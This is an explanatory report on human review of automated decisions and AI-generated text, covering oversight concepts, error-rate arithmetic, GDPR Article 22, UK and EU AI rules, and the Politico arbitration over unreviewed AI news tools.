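# Human-in-the-loop requirements: what human review of automated decisions and content demands, and what it costs in efficiency and competence

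## What a human in the loop is, and what the person is there to do

A human in the loop is a person who must approve or decide each output of an automated system, such as a draft, score or recommendation, before it takes effect. Legislators, hospitals, armies and news organisations all use the phrase, and many rules now require such a person. This report calls that person the reviewer, whatever their job title.

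Two simple pipelines serve as examples. In a newsroom, a language model turns a police press release into a short news item, and a duty editor reads it and presses "publish". In a benefits office, a system scores a claim for housing support and recommends whether to pay it, and a caseworker signs the decision.

### In, on and over the loop

The duty editor is in the loop as long as each item waits in a queue until she presses the button. If the newsroom changes one setting so that items publish automatically after ten minutes unless she stops them, she is on the loop, though her title and screen stay the same. The system now acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. If she only decides which subjects the model may cover and reads a sample of last week's items every Monday, she is over the loop. People in that position set the rules and check overall results, but do not intervene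 in individual outputs. The caseworker's job can change in the same way.

| Arrangement | The duty editor | The caseworker | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Presses "publish" on each item | Signs each decision | Nothing takes effect |
| On the loop | Can stop an item within ten minutes | Can halt a decision before it goes out | Every output takes effect |
| Over the loop | Sets permitted subjects, reads a weekly sample | Sets scoring thresholds, checks monthly error figures | Every output takes effect under the old rules |

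Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person "in the loop" from a person "on the loop" by their causal role. A process with a person in the loop produces no output without them, while a person on the loop can redirect a process that runs without them. An influential older scale of automation places these arrangements at adjacent levels. At level five, the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux argue convincingly that the person's role changes in kind between these levels, although the scale presents the change as one more small step.

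They treat the bottom row of the table as a remote form of being on the loop, while Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call it "over the loop". Timing sets it apart. A caseworker who checks Friday's decisions before the payment run can still stop a wrong one. If he reads them a week later, he can only change how the system treats the next claimants. Darapaneni and colleagues also describe how each arrangement usually fails: people in the loop over-rely on the machine (automation bias) or approve without looking once the volume rises, people on the loop lose vigilance or tire of alerts, and people over the loop discover harm to individuals late.

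Writers use the term loosely, however. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, count anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision as in the loop, including people others would describe as on the loop. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, sort arrangements by how much the person can contribute to the result. In their example of a route planner, a driver who can only take or ignore the one route offered is doing "trivial monitoring". One who picks among several routes performs an "endpoint action", and one who exchanges questions and answers with the planner, which may end up suggesting the train, has an "involved interaction". An editor who can publish or reject an item but cannot change its wording is fully in the loop for Baum and Laux, because the output needs her decision, but a trivial monitor for Chiodo and colleagues,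 because she can contribute little to it.

Neither classification measures how well she does the job. Baum and Laux consider a person in the loop if her sign-off is mandatory, however routine it becomes. But *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) points out that an approval step people complete as a matter of routine provides no oversight. Approving an output without examining it is called rubber-stamping. In substantive review, someone with the ability and authority to change or reject an output examines its content. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the loop metaphor because it suggests safety while hiding what the person does, much as greenwashing suggests care for the environment.

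### What the reviewer is for

Rules that require a human reviewer rarely state why. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person in the loop may play. Their list covers the five purposes behind most arguments for review.

The plainest purpose of human review is to catch errors, as when an editor notices that the model has given the victim's age as the suspect's. Michigan shows what can happen without this check. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them did not check, and began to take money from the wages and tax refunds of those who failed to reply. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 percent of these fraud findings were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44 percent were still wrong. The cases that people reviewed may have differed from the rest,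 so the gap does not reliably measure what review achieved.

A reviewer may also be there to take over when the system fails. If the model goes down on election night, the editor writes the items herself.

A person may also be there to add judgement, which can be needed even when the system works exactly as its makers intended. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is sound for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a physician who knows the patient can adjust it.

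The fourth purpose is to give the affected person a hearing, in which she can explain her situation to someone who can give reasons in return. Some writers regard this as a matter of dignity, since a decision based on data alone reduces a person to a record. A hearing may also affect whether people accept the result. A study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, which Crootof and colleagues cite, found that people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved in it.

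Finally, adding a reviewer can make someone answerable for the decision. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) gives the usual reasoning, which is that a person who will bear the consequences of a mistake has a reason to prevent it. The danger is that the organisation gains only a person to blame. M. C. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

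Crootof and colleagues add less idealistic reasons for having a human in the loop, including slowing a process down, protecting jobs and showing the public that someone has acted.

An arrangement can serve one of these purposes and fail another, because they require different powers. A caseworker who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. One who is there to explain a decision needs to understand how the system reached it, but doesn't need the power to alter it. One who is there to take the blame only needs to be present. A motor vehicle clerk who says "that's all the computer will let me do" gives the customer someone to talk to but corrects nothing. A caseworker who silently repairs bad scores catches errors but gives no claimant a hearing. American safety regulators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had handed control back to the driver less than one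 second before impact. Those drivers were formally in charge at the moment of collision but had too little time to take over effectively.

### What oversight requires

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a working definition of human oversight that grew out of a 2025 seminar spanning computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and they intervene when their professional judgement, a set criterion or the law calls for it. The work is often spread across several people and levels of an organisation. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

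Because oversight must be "deliberate", an editor who happens to spot a mistake in a published item counts as an overseer only if the newsroom has given her that task and prepared her for it.

Effective oversight, on this account, comes in three increasingly demanding forms. In handover, a person must take control when the system breaks down or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person must recognise bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, the person must intervene on bad outputs and trust good ones well enough that person and system together outperform either alone. An editor who rewrites every draft, including the sound ones, may achieve error detection but not synergy.

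Because the definition concerns risk, it fits the purposes of catching errors and taking over better than that of giving someone a hearing. Baum and Laux are stricter about who counts as an overseer. In their view an overseer stands outside the process, so a person whose click the process needs is one of its working parts. The same individual may hold both roles, but then she is checking a process that she helps to run, and they recommend an independent overseer at another level of the organisation. Gaube and colleagues also let one person be both user and overseer, and give the example of a radiologist who corrects a diagnostic system and reports its recurring faults. (Baum and Laux are both among the paper's authors, so the agreement is no surprise.)

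Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. Each condition is easiest to see in a reviewer who lacks only that one.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A caseworker may know that a refusal is wrong, be alert and want to stop it, but he lacks causal power if pressing "override" only sends his objection to a folder that nobody opens while the refusal letter goes out. Sterz and colleagues call such a choice a "pseudo-option", like a stop button that does not work.

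Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. An editor who sees only the finished text, and not the press release it was based on, cannot tell that the model has changed a figure, even if she has full authority to reject the item, is thinking clearly and wants to get it right.

Self-control is the capacity to choose any available course of action and follow through with it. Severe lack of sleep or the work itself can remove it. Sterz and colleagues describe someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles. This overseer has a working stop button, knows the risks and means well, but the job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering.

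An overseer has fitting intentions when their aims suit the role. A university admissions overseer may understand the ranking system perfectly and have the power to overrule it, but use that power to push down applicants of colour. Milder cases are more common in offices. For example, a caseworker who must report every departure from the system's recommendation may let a doubtful refusal stand to avoid the paperwork.

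Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together what make a person morally responsible for an outcome. So the caseworker whose override button does not work cannot become responsible for the refusal by signing it. Darapaneni and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about an imagined reviewer of some 300 loan-servicing proposals a day, who has about a minute and a half for each in an eight-hour shift. They argue that her approvals do not shift accountability away from the lender, though they add that no court has yet ruled on how to divide accountability.

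Sterz and colleagues derive the four conditions from conceptual argument and leave open how much of each is enough in a given setting. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) is far less hopeful. Policies that demand "meaningful" oversight typically require that the reviewer be free to override the system, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. The paper argues that these requirements are either unlikely to improve decisions or extremely hard to meet. It notes that many reviewers can already override the system, and that most evidence suggests this does not improve outcomes. This is consistent with Sterz and colleagues' view that causal power alone is never sufficient, but it leaves open how many real workplaces satisfy all four conditions at once.

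### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistakes. A miss is an error that the reviewer lets through, and a false alarm is a correct output that the reviewer rejects. The expected number of each depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of outputs that are wrong before review.

Suppose the benefits system issues 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong, a base rate of 5 percent. The caseworker catches 80 percent of the wrong ones and rejects 10 percent of the correct ones.

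| | Recommendation wrong | Recommendation correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker rejects | 40 (caught) | 95 (false alarms) | 135 |
| Caseworker approves | 10 (misses) | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The caseworker is fairly good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, but 95 of his 135 rejections are mistakes. If the system improves until 1 percent of its recommendations are wrong, he will catch 8 errors and raise 99 false alarms in 1,000 cases. A single accuracy figure does not separate caught errors from false alarms. In the table he decides 895 of 1,000 cases correctly, while a colleague who approves everything unread would be right on 950 and would miss every error.

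A reviewer who rejects more readily will usually catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. How readily to reject depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check other systems' work, adds up the two kinds of mistake, weighting each by its damage. In the table, the caseworker prevents 40 misses but raises 95 false alarms, so by this measure his review is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 2.4 times the damage of a false alarm. At the lower base rate, that threshold is above 12 times.

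That sum leaves out two other losses. One is time, both the hours reviewers spend and the delay while each output waits. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

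Reviewers can also lose skill. Faas and colleagues observe that experts are moving from doing a task themselves to overseeing a system that does it. An editor who approves drafts writes fewer of her own, and a caseworker who signs recommendations assesses fewer claims from scratch. If their skills fade from lack of practice, which is known as deskilling, they will be less able to spot bad outputs or do the work themselves when the system fails.

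## What the law counts as meaningful human review of a decision

If a caseworker signs whatever an automated system recommends, whether that counts as human review in law depends on the rule. Some European and British rules give people rights against decisions that no person made, so a regulator or court must decide whether anyone really took part in a particular decision. Other rules require the companies and offices responsible for a system to build and staff it so that people can oversee it.

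### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contains the best-known right of this sort. It protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as a refusal of housing support. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying solely on automated processing when assessing human behaviour.

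Under the article's three exceptions, an organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

Human review therefore matters both before and after a decision takes effect. Article 22 does not apply if a person genuinely takes part beforehand. If a decision is lawfully automated in full, the affected person can often demand that someone look at the case afterwards. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, similarly distinguishes review that determines whether a decision is "solely automated" from review that is a duty in its own right.

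Regulators do not read "solely" so literally that an office could avoid the article by having someone press a button. In 2019 the ICO, the British data protection regulator, summarised its own guidance and that of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities. Under that guidance, reviewers should not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation. They must weigh and interpret it, and they need enough standing and knowledge to reject it, so that their involvement can change the result. For reviews carried out after a decision has been made, EDPB guidance quoted by the ICO calls for a thorough assessment by someone with "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision".

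These are regulators' readings, and the biggest recent case does little to test them because the dispute is over whether humans reviewed the decisions at all, not how much a reviewer must do. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber about €825 million, which Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* describes as the second-largest GDPR penalty yet. According to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems had suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed and claims it never automated permanent removals, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext.

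### When a score is already the decision

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a subtler arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its business partners, not SCHUFA itself, made the decisions about contracts.

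The court applied Article 22 in three steps. First, there must be a decision, and the court read that word broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and nobody disputed that the score did. Third, the decision must affect the person significantly, and the court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself the automated decision.

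The CJEU's main reason was that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could be left without an explanation of the logic behind her score. The credit agency would not owe her one, and the bank generally could not give her one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody has objected.

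The result depends on a finding of fact about how banks use the score, as a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The score would be harder to call a decision at a bank whose staff regularly lend to people with poor scores. If a contractor scores claims for the benefits office, and the office refuses nearly everyone below a certain mark, the contractor could be making automated decisions even though a caseworker signs every letter. But the judgment does not specify how closely the caseworker would have to read a file for his own decision to count as human.

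Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Rijo notes that it included an attempt to move away from reading the article as a prohibition. By March 2026 member state governments were resisting. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights campaign group EDRi, reports that their first compromise text appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had settled their negotiating position on 21 October. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, lists several GDPR amendments in that position but none to Article 22. Parliament still had to agree its own position before talks on a final text could begin. The original article applies until the institutions adopt a new text.

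### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept a copy of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but replaced it on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations may now generally let machines make significant decisions alone, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

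The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* also states the test that regulators had previously read into the word "solely". It defines a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal traits such as reliability or health. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations specifying cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

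Under the old rule, an organisation could make a forbidden decision permissible by adding a human reviewer. Fully automated decisions are now usually allowed, so a token reviewer mostly helps an organisation avoid providing safeguards.

The most detailed account of the British test is a draft, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). For involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should:

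- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO expects reviewers to meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases have no human involvement. A caseworker on the loop who can stop any decision but opens only one file in ten is therefore meaningfully involved in at most a tenth of the decisions. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as meaningful involvement either. In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, a system flags an employee's clocking-in data for lateness, and a personnel manager reviews the data and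 then decides to issue a warning. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved.

The guidance is not final. The ICO published the draft for consultation on 31 March 2026, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still refers to its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The ICO has reason to clarify the idea of meaningful involvement, since its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply it inconsistently.

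### Duties to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes at the problem from the other end. It places duties on the provider, who develops a system, and on the deployer, who uses it at work. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that help public authorities decide who is entitled to benefits. (Published text comes under Article 50, which has its own test of human review.)

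Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds them into the system or identifies them for the deployer to put in place. The article also lists five things the system must enable an overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

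| What the overseer must be able to do | In the benefits office | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The caseworker knows that the score is unreliable for self-employed claimants | How much understanding is enough |
| Remain aware of automation bias | He has learned that people tend to accept recommendations too readily | Whether he can resist the tendency |
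| Interpret the output correctly | He knows whether "72" is a probability or a rank | Whether he must see the claimant's file |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | He can award support that the system advised refusing | Whether he ever does so |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | He can halt a batch of faulty decisions | How quickly he must notice the fault |

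This list covers two of the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out, causal power and epistemic access, fairly well. Awareness of automation bias is a weak substitute for a third condition, self-control, because a reviewer who knows about the bias can still give in to it when tired.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. Having someone monitor the system can be enough, if that person understands it and can stop it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a name on a list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

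If each of the two people catches 80 percent of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, only 4 percent of false matches get past both. If the same resemblances tend to fool both people, the second check adds much less. The Act's preamble suggests that it could be enough for the system's logs to record the two verifications automatically. Those logs would record that two people confirmed the match, but not how carefully they checked it. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the settings where a false match can do the most harm.

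Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit and border control, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them because standards and guidance were not ready. The law firm Cobalt gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Systems already on the market by those dates generally come under the rules only if their design changes substantially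 afterwards, though the Act as adopted in 2024 set a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

Under the GDPR, adding a genuine reviewer can take a decision outside Article 22, but the European Commission sees the AI Act differently. According to another law firm, Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines take the view that human involvement cannot change what a system is for and so has no effect on whether it is high-risk. On that view, the benefits office's system would still be high-risk with caseworkers involved, and the office would need to provide proper oversight. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and Duball could give no date for a final version in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

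The EU's Digital Services Act combines the two approaches. A platform may remove a post automatically, but if the user complains through the platform's internal system, Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff and not solely by automated means. "Supervision" is a looser standard than the ICO's criteria. A moderator who reads each complaint would plainly meet it, but it is less clear whether one who approves fifty proposed rejections at once would.

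### Three hard cases

Consider a clerk who has full authority to override a system but has accepted all of its last 1,000 recommendations. The ICO warned in 2019 that such decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). Agreement alone proves little. If the system is wrong in 5 percent of cases, the clerk has almost certainly missed errors, probably about fifty of them. If it is wrong once in 1,000 cases, even a perfect reviewer has about a 37 percent chance of finding nothing to correct. To judge the clerk's review, a regulator would need to know the system's error rate or see evidence of the clerk's work on individual files.

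The clerk may also have stayed silent for fear of trouble, and the ICO wanted reviewers to be confident that they would not be penalised for overriding. The AI Act's requirements are easier for this arrangement to meet. Article 14 requires that the clerk be able to override, and he can. Article 26 requires that he have competence and authority, and he may have both. British law sets an even looser test for its intelligence services. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, their decisions are not "entirely automated" as long as the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Because the opportunity is enough, the clerk's role would meet that test even if he never opened a file.

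A reviewer who sees only a name and a score fails the ICO's last criterion, even if she is diligent and often hesitates, because she cannot take into account data she cannot see. If she also follows the score almost every time, SCHUFA suggests that the decision was made when someone else's system produced it. The AI Act is less clear. A provider could help her interpret the score by explaining precisely what it means, without giving her the claimant's file. Whether that makes her oversight "effective" would depend on the risk. For a benefits claim it should not count as effective, because an overseer who cannot compare the score with the facts can detect only errors that make the score itself look odd.

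A reviewer who spends two minutes on each file handles 240 files in an eight-hour shift. None of these laws sets a minimum time, and a fixed number would be hard to defend because files differ so much. Two minutes may be enough to check a week of clocking-in records, but not to assess forty pages of medical and financial evidence. The ICO's criteria can cover this indirectly, since a reviewer who has no time to read the relevant data cannot have taken it into account. The AI Act's duty to give overseers "necessary support" could reasonably include enough time, though the text does not mention time. A regulator therefore has to argue from the length of the files and the number of cases per shift, both of which an employer can usually produce.

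### Keeping up competence, and proving it

All the laws that require capable reviewers leave capability undefined. The AI Act refers to "necessary" competence and the Digital Services Act to "appropriately qualified" staff, while the ICO's draft calls for people who are "suitably trained and qualified". None of them sets a test, a pass mark or a deadline for retraining, or requires reviewers to keep deciding some cases without the system's help. A caseworker who learned to assess claims years ago and has only approved the system's scores since could still be formally qualified after losing most of that skill.

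The 2026 amendments slightly weakened the AI Act's original requirement that organisations ensure their staff have a sufficient understanding of AI. As Cobalt explains, reasonable measures to promote that understanding, such as training courses, are now enough. The duty covers only knowledge of AI, so it would not help a caseworker who understands the scoring model but has forgotten the housing rules.

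Proving that a review was meaningful is a separate difficulty. Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it handles personal data lawfully, so it cannot simply leave a complainant to prove that the review was a sham. The records that the ICO recommends can show who looked at a case, when, and what they changed, but not how many errors the reviewer missed, because a missed error and a correct approval look the same in the log. To distinguish them, an organisation would have to re-examine a sample of approved cases independently or plant known errors among real cases, and these laws do not expressly require either.

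## What counts as human review or editorial control of published text

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires publishers to label AI-generated or AI-altered text, such as news, that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. This rule took effect on 2 August 2026, well ahead of the Act's high-risk rules. The article does not require human review, but it exempts text that has undergone human review or editorial control if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

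The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to qualify. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. But the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the rule, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*. Another firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The media company would have to pay it, because the Commission treats the company, not the journalists it employs, as the "deployer" of the AI system.

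Public interest is a broad category that includes politics, courts, policing, health, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate in public. The duty editor's crime items are therefore included. The rule does not cover fantasy novels or most advertisements. It also does not cover a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user, if only that user can see it.

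### Who may review, and what they must do

Under paragraph 133 of the guidelines, a publisher qualifies for the exemption only if somebody reviews or controls the text and somebody is responsible for it.

Paragraph 134 gives two ways to meet the first condition. Human review means that one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examine the substance of the text, as academic peer reviewers do. They must at least check its facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or editorial body exercises control in practice, with authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds, such as false information or untrustworthy sources.

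Under the European Commission's definitions, a reviewer must know the subject and an editor must have the power to stop publication, but neither definition mentions both. Read literally, they would let a newspaper leave the label off an AI-written article about a drug trial because a doctor had checked it, even if the doctor could not have stopped its publication. The ICO's draft test for decisions about individuals is stricter on this point, since the same person should have both understanding and authority.

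The guidelines also leave open how thorough fact-checking must be. If the duty editor compares an item with the police press release, she will notice that the model has swapped two people's ages, but not that the police named the wrong street. Phoning a witness might catch the second mistake but would take much longer. Publishers may cite professional standards to show that they comply, so a regulator would probably start from how careful newsrooms check human-written copy.

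Paragraph 135 is clearer about what does not count:

- checks of spelling, grammar or other formalities;
- an editorial policy that merely exists;
- automated review;
- cursory approval by someone who has not engaged with the substance.

In one of the Commission's examples, a second AI system reviews and edits the articles, and a human editor then gives them a superficial check for grammar. Those articles need a label. Any item published automatically before the duty editor has examined it also needs one, so being on the loop does not qualify for the exemption. Reading a sample after publication does not qualify either.

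The second condition, editorial responsibility, means ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text. An individual, an editorial board or a company can hold it, and the public should be able to find the holder's identity and contact details easily. EU media law defines the same phrase differently, as effective control over what a publication contains, whether or not anyone is legally liable for it. Media companies may rely on their existing editorial processes to qualify. Other publishers, such as a listed company that issues AI-written sustainability reports, can sign an approved code of practice to help show that they comply.

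### A summary, a translation and a headline

Suppose a reporter writes that a council has voted to consult residents on closing a library. Her editor approves the article, and software then adds a summary stating that the council has voted to close the library. The editor's approval does not cover the summary, which is a new text. The European Commission lists an AI-generated summary of a human-written article among the texts that need a label unless someone reviews or controls them. To qualify for the exemption, someone must check the summary against the article. If the software writes a new summary each time the reporter updates the story, someone must check every new version.

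An AI translation of a human-written article also needs human review to avoid the label. If the original says that the mayor "allegedly" took a bribe and the translation drops the word, an editor who reads only the language of the translation sees a fluent sentence that misstates the original. The guidelines require knowledge of the subject and do not mention languages, but they also require a check of accuracy, which she cannot do without reading the original. Another AI system could translate the text back for her and might expose the mistake, but this could not replace a review by someone who knows both languages.

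Paragraph 136 treats content that AI modifies, supplements or reformulates after sign-off as AI-generated or manipulated, even if a person wrote every word of the original. Any substantive AI change at that stage voids the exemption. For example, if an editor approves an article headed "Minister questioned over contract" and a tool designed to increase clicks changes this to "Minister faces fraud inquiry", the exemption no longer applies, because nobody has reviewed the headline that readers see.

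It is less clear whether trivial changes count, because the paragraph first covers any reformulation and then only "substantive" intervention. A tool that shortens "Thursday" to "Thu" probably does no harm. It is also unclear whether a changed headline requires a label on the headline alone or on the whole article. A newsroom can avoid both problems by having the editor approve the final wording, or approve several headlines in advance and let the tool choose only among them.

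### The Politico arbitration

An arbitrator had to decide whether Politico, an American political news publisher, had kept a promise in its union contract to have humans oversee AI. The contract with the Washington-Baltimore News Guild (2024) runs from February 2024 to January 2027. Politico must give the union 60 days' notice of new AI technology that will materially and substantively affect its members' duties, and must bargain over the effects if the union asks. If the two sides cannot agree, Politico may still go ahead with the technology.

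The commitment to oversight has no such exception. If Politico or its employees use AI to "supplement or assist in their newsgathering", the use must comply with Politico's standards of journalistic ethics and "involve human oversight", but the contract does not define oversight.

The dispute concerned two products. Live Summaries displayed AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate prominently on the home page. Capitol AI Report-Builder produced 500-word reports for Politico Pro subscribers, with headlines and citations to articles by named journalists. Staff complained that its output described a lobbying effort by a fictional guild of basket weavers, according to Semafor's *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*.

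Politico's management argued that these AI experiments did not have to meet editorial standards. Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, testified that Report-Builder sat "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff did not review its output. *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) relays this from Nieman Lab's report on the hearing transcript. Asked whether he would publish some of the faulty output as articles, Schatz replied that it "does not reflect reality, so in that sense, no".

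Politico's argument about scope was reasonable, because the oversight clause covers newsgathering and a tool that repackages finished articles for subscribers does not obviously gather news. But its defence was circular where it relied on the absence of review. If editorial standards applied only to text that editors review, a publisher could avoid a promise of oversight by not reviewing the text.

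The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the winning side's account, reports that he found both products in breach. Politico published Live Summaries without human editing and did not correct their factual errors or missing context. Report-Builder's reports contained "glaring errors" and had no editorial review. Politico had also given the union neither notice nor a chance to bargain. The arbitrator accepted that AI is faster, but found that, as Politico had used it, AI could not yet match the accuracy and reliability of human work.

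He must have counted both products as aids to newsgathering, since he found a breach of the oversight clause. TokenRing (2025), a syndicated page and a weak source, reports that he explicitly rejected Politico's narrower interpretation. MediaPost had described Politico's summary tool as subject to editorial control, but added that it updated copy so quickly that editors could barely keep up. Under the Commission's guidelines, too, editorial control would not count if editors held it but did not exercise it.

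Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision, according to *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025). After months of negotiation, the company agreed in 2026 to close Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, NewsGuild announced in *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. Politico could have kept Report-Builder and assigned an editor to check each report, but subscribers would have lost the instant delivery it had promised them.

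The arbitrator did not have to decide how much review would have been enough, because nobody had reviewed either product's output. The contract covered a product that Article 50(4) might not cover. A report that software writes for one subscriber resembles the chatbot summary that the Commission places outside the rule. An EU publisher could perhaps sell such reports without human review or the label that Article 50(4) requires.

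### New York's FAIR News Act

New York legislators first tried to make review compulsory. Senator Patricia Fahy's July 2025 bill, the *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (New York State Senate, 2025), covered news content that generative AI created wholly or in material part. It would have required a human worker with authority to approve, deny or modify such content to review it before publication. Most of the content would have needed a label even after review. The bill also required employers to tell journalists how they used AI to create content, and barred them from using it to displace staff.

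In 2026 an amended New York State Senate version dropped the review duty and the protections for workers. The bill contains no explanation for the change. A law that regulates how newspapers edit is probably harder to defend under the First Amendment than one that requires a label, though compulsory labels raise free-speech questions too.

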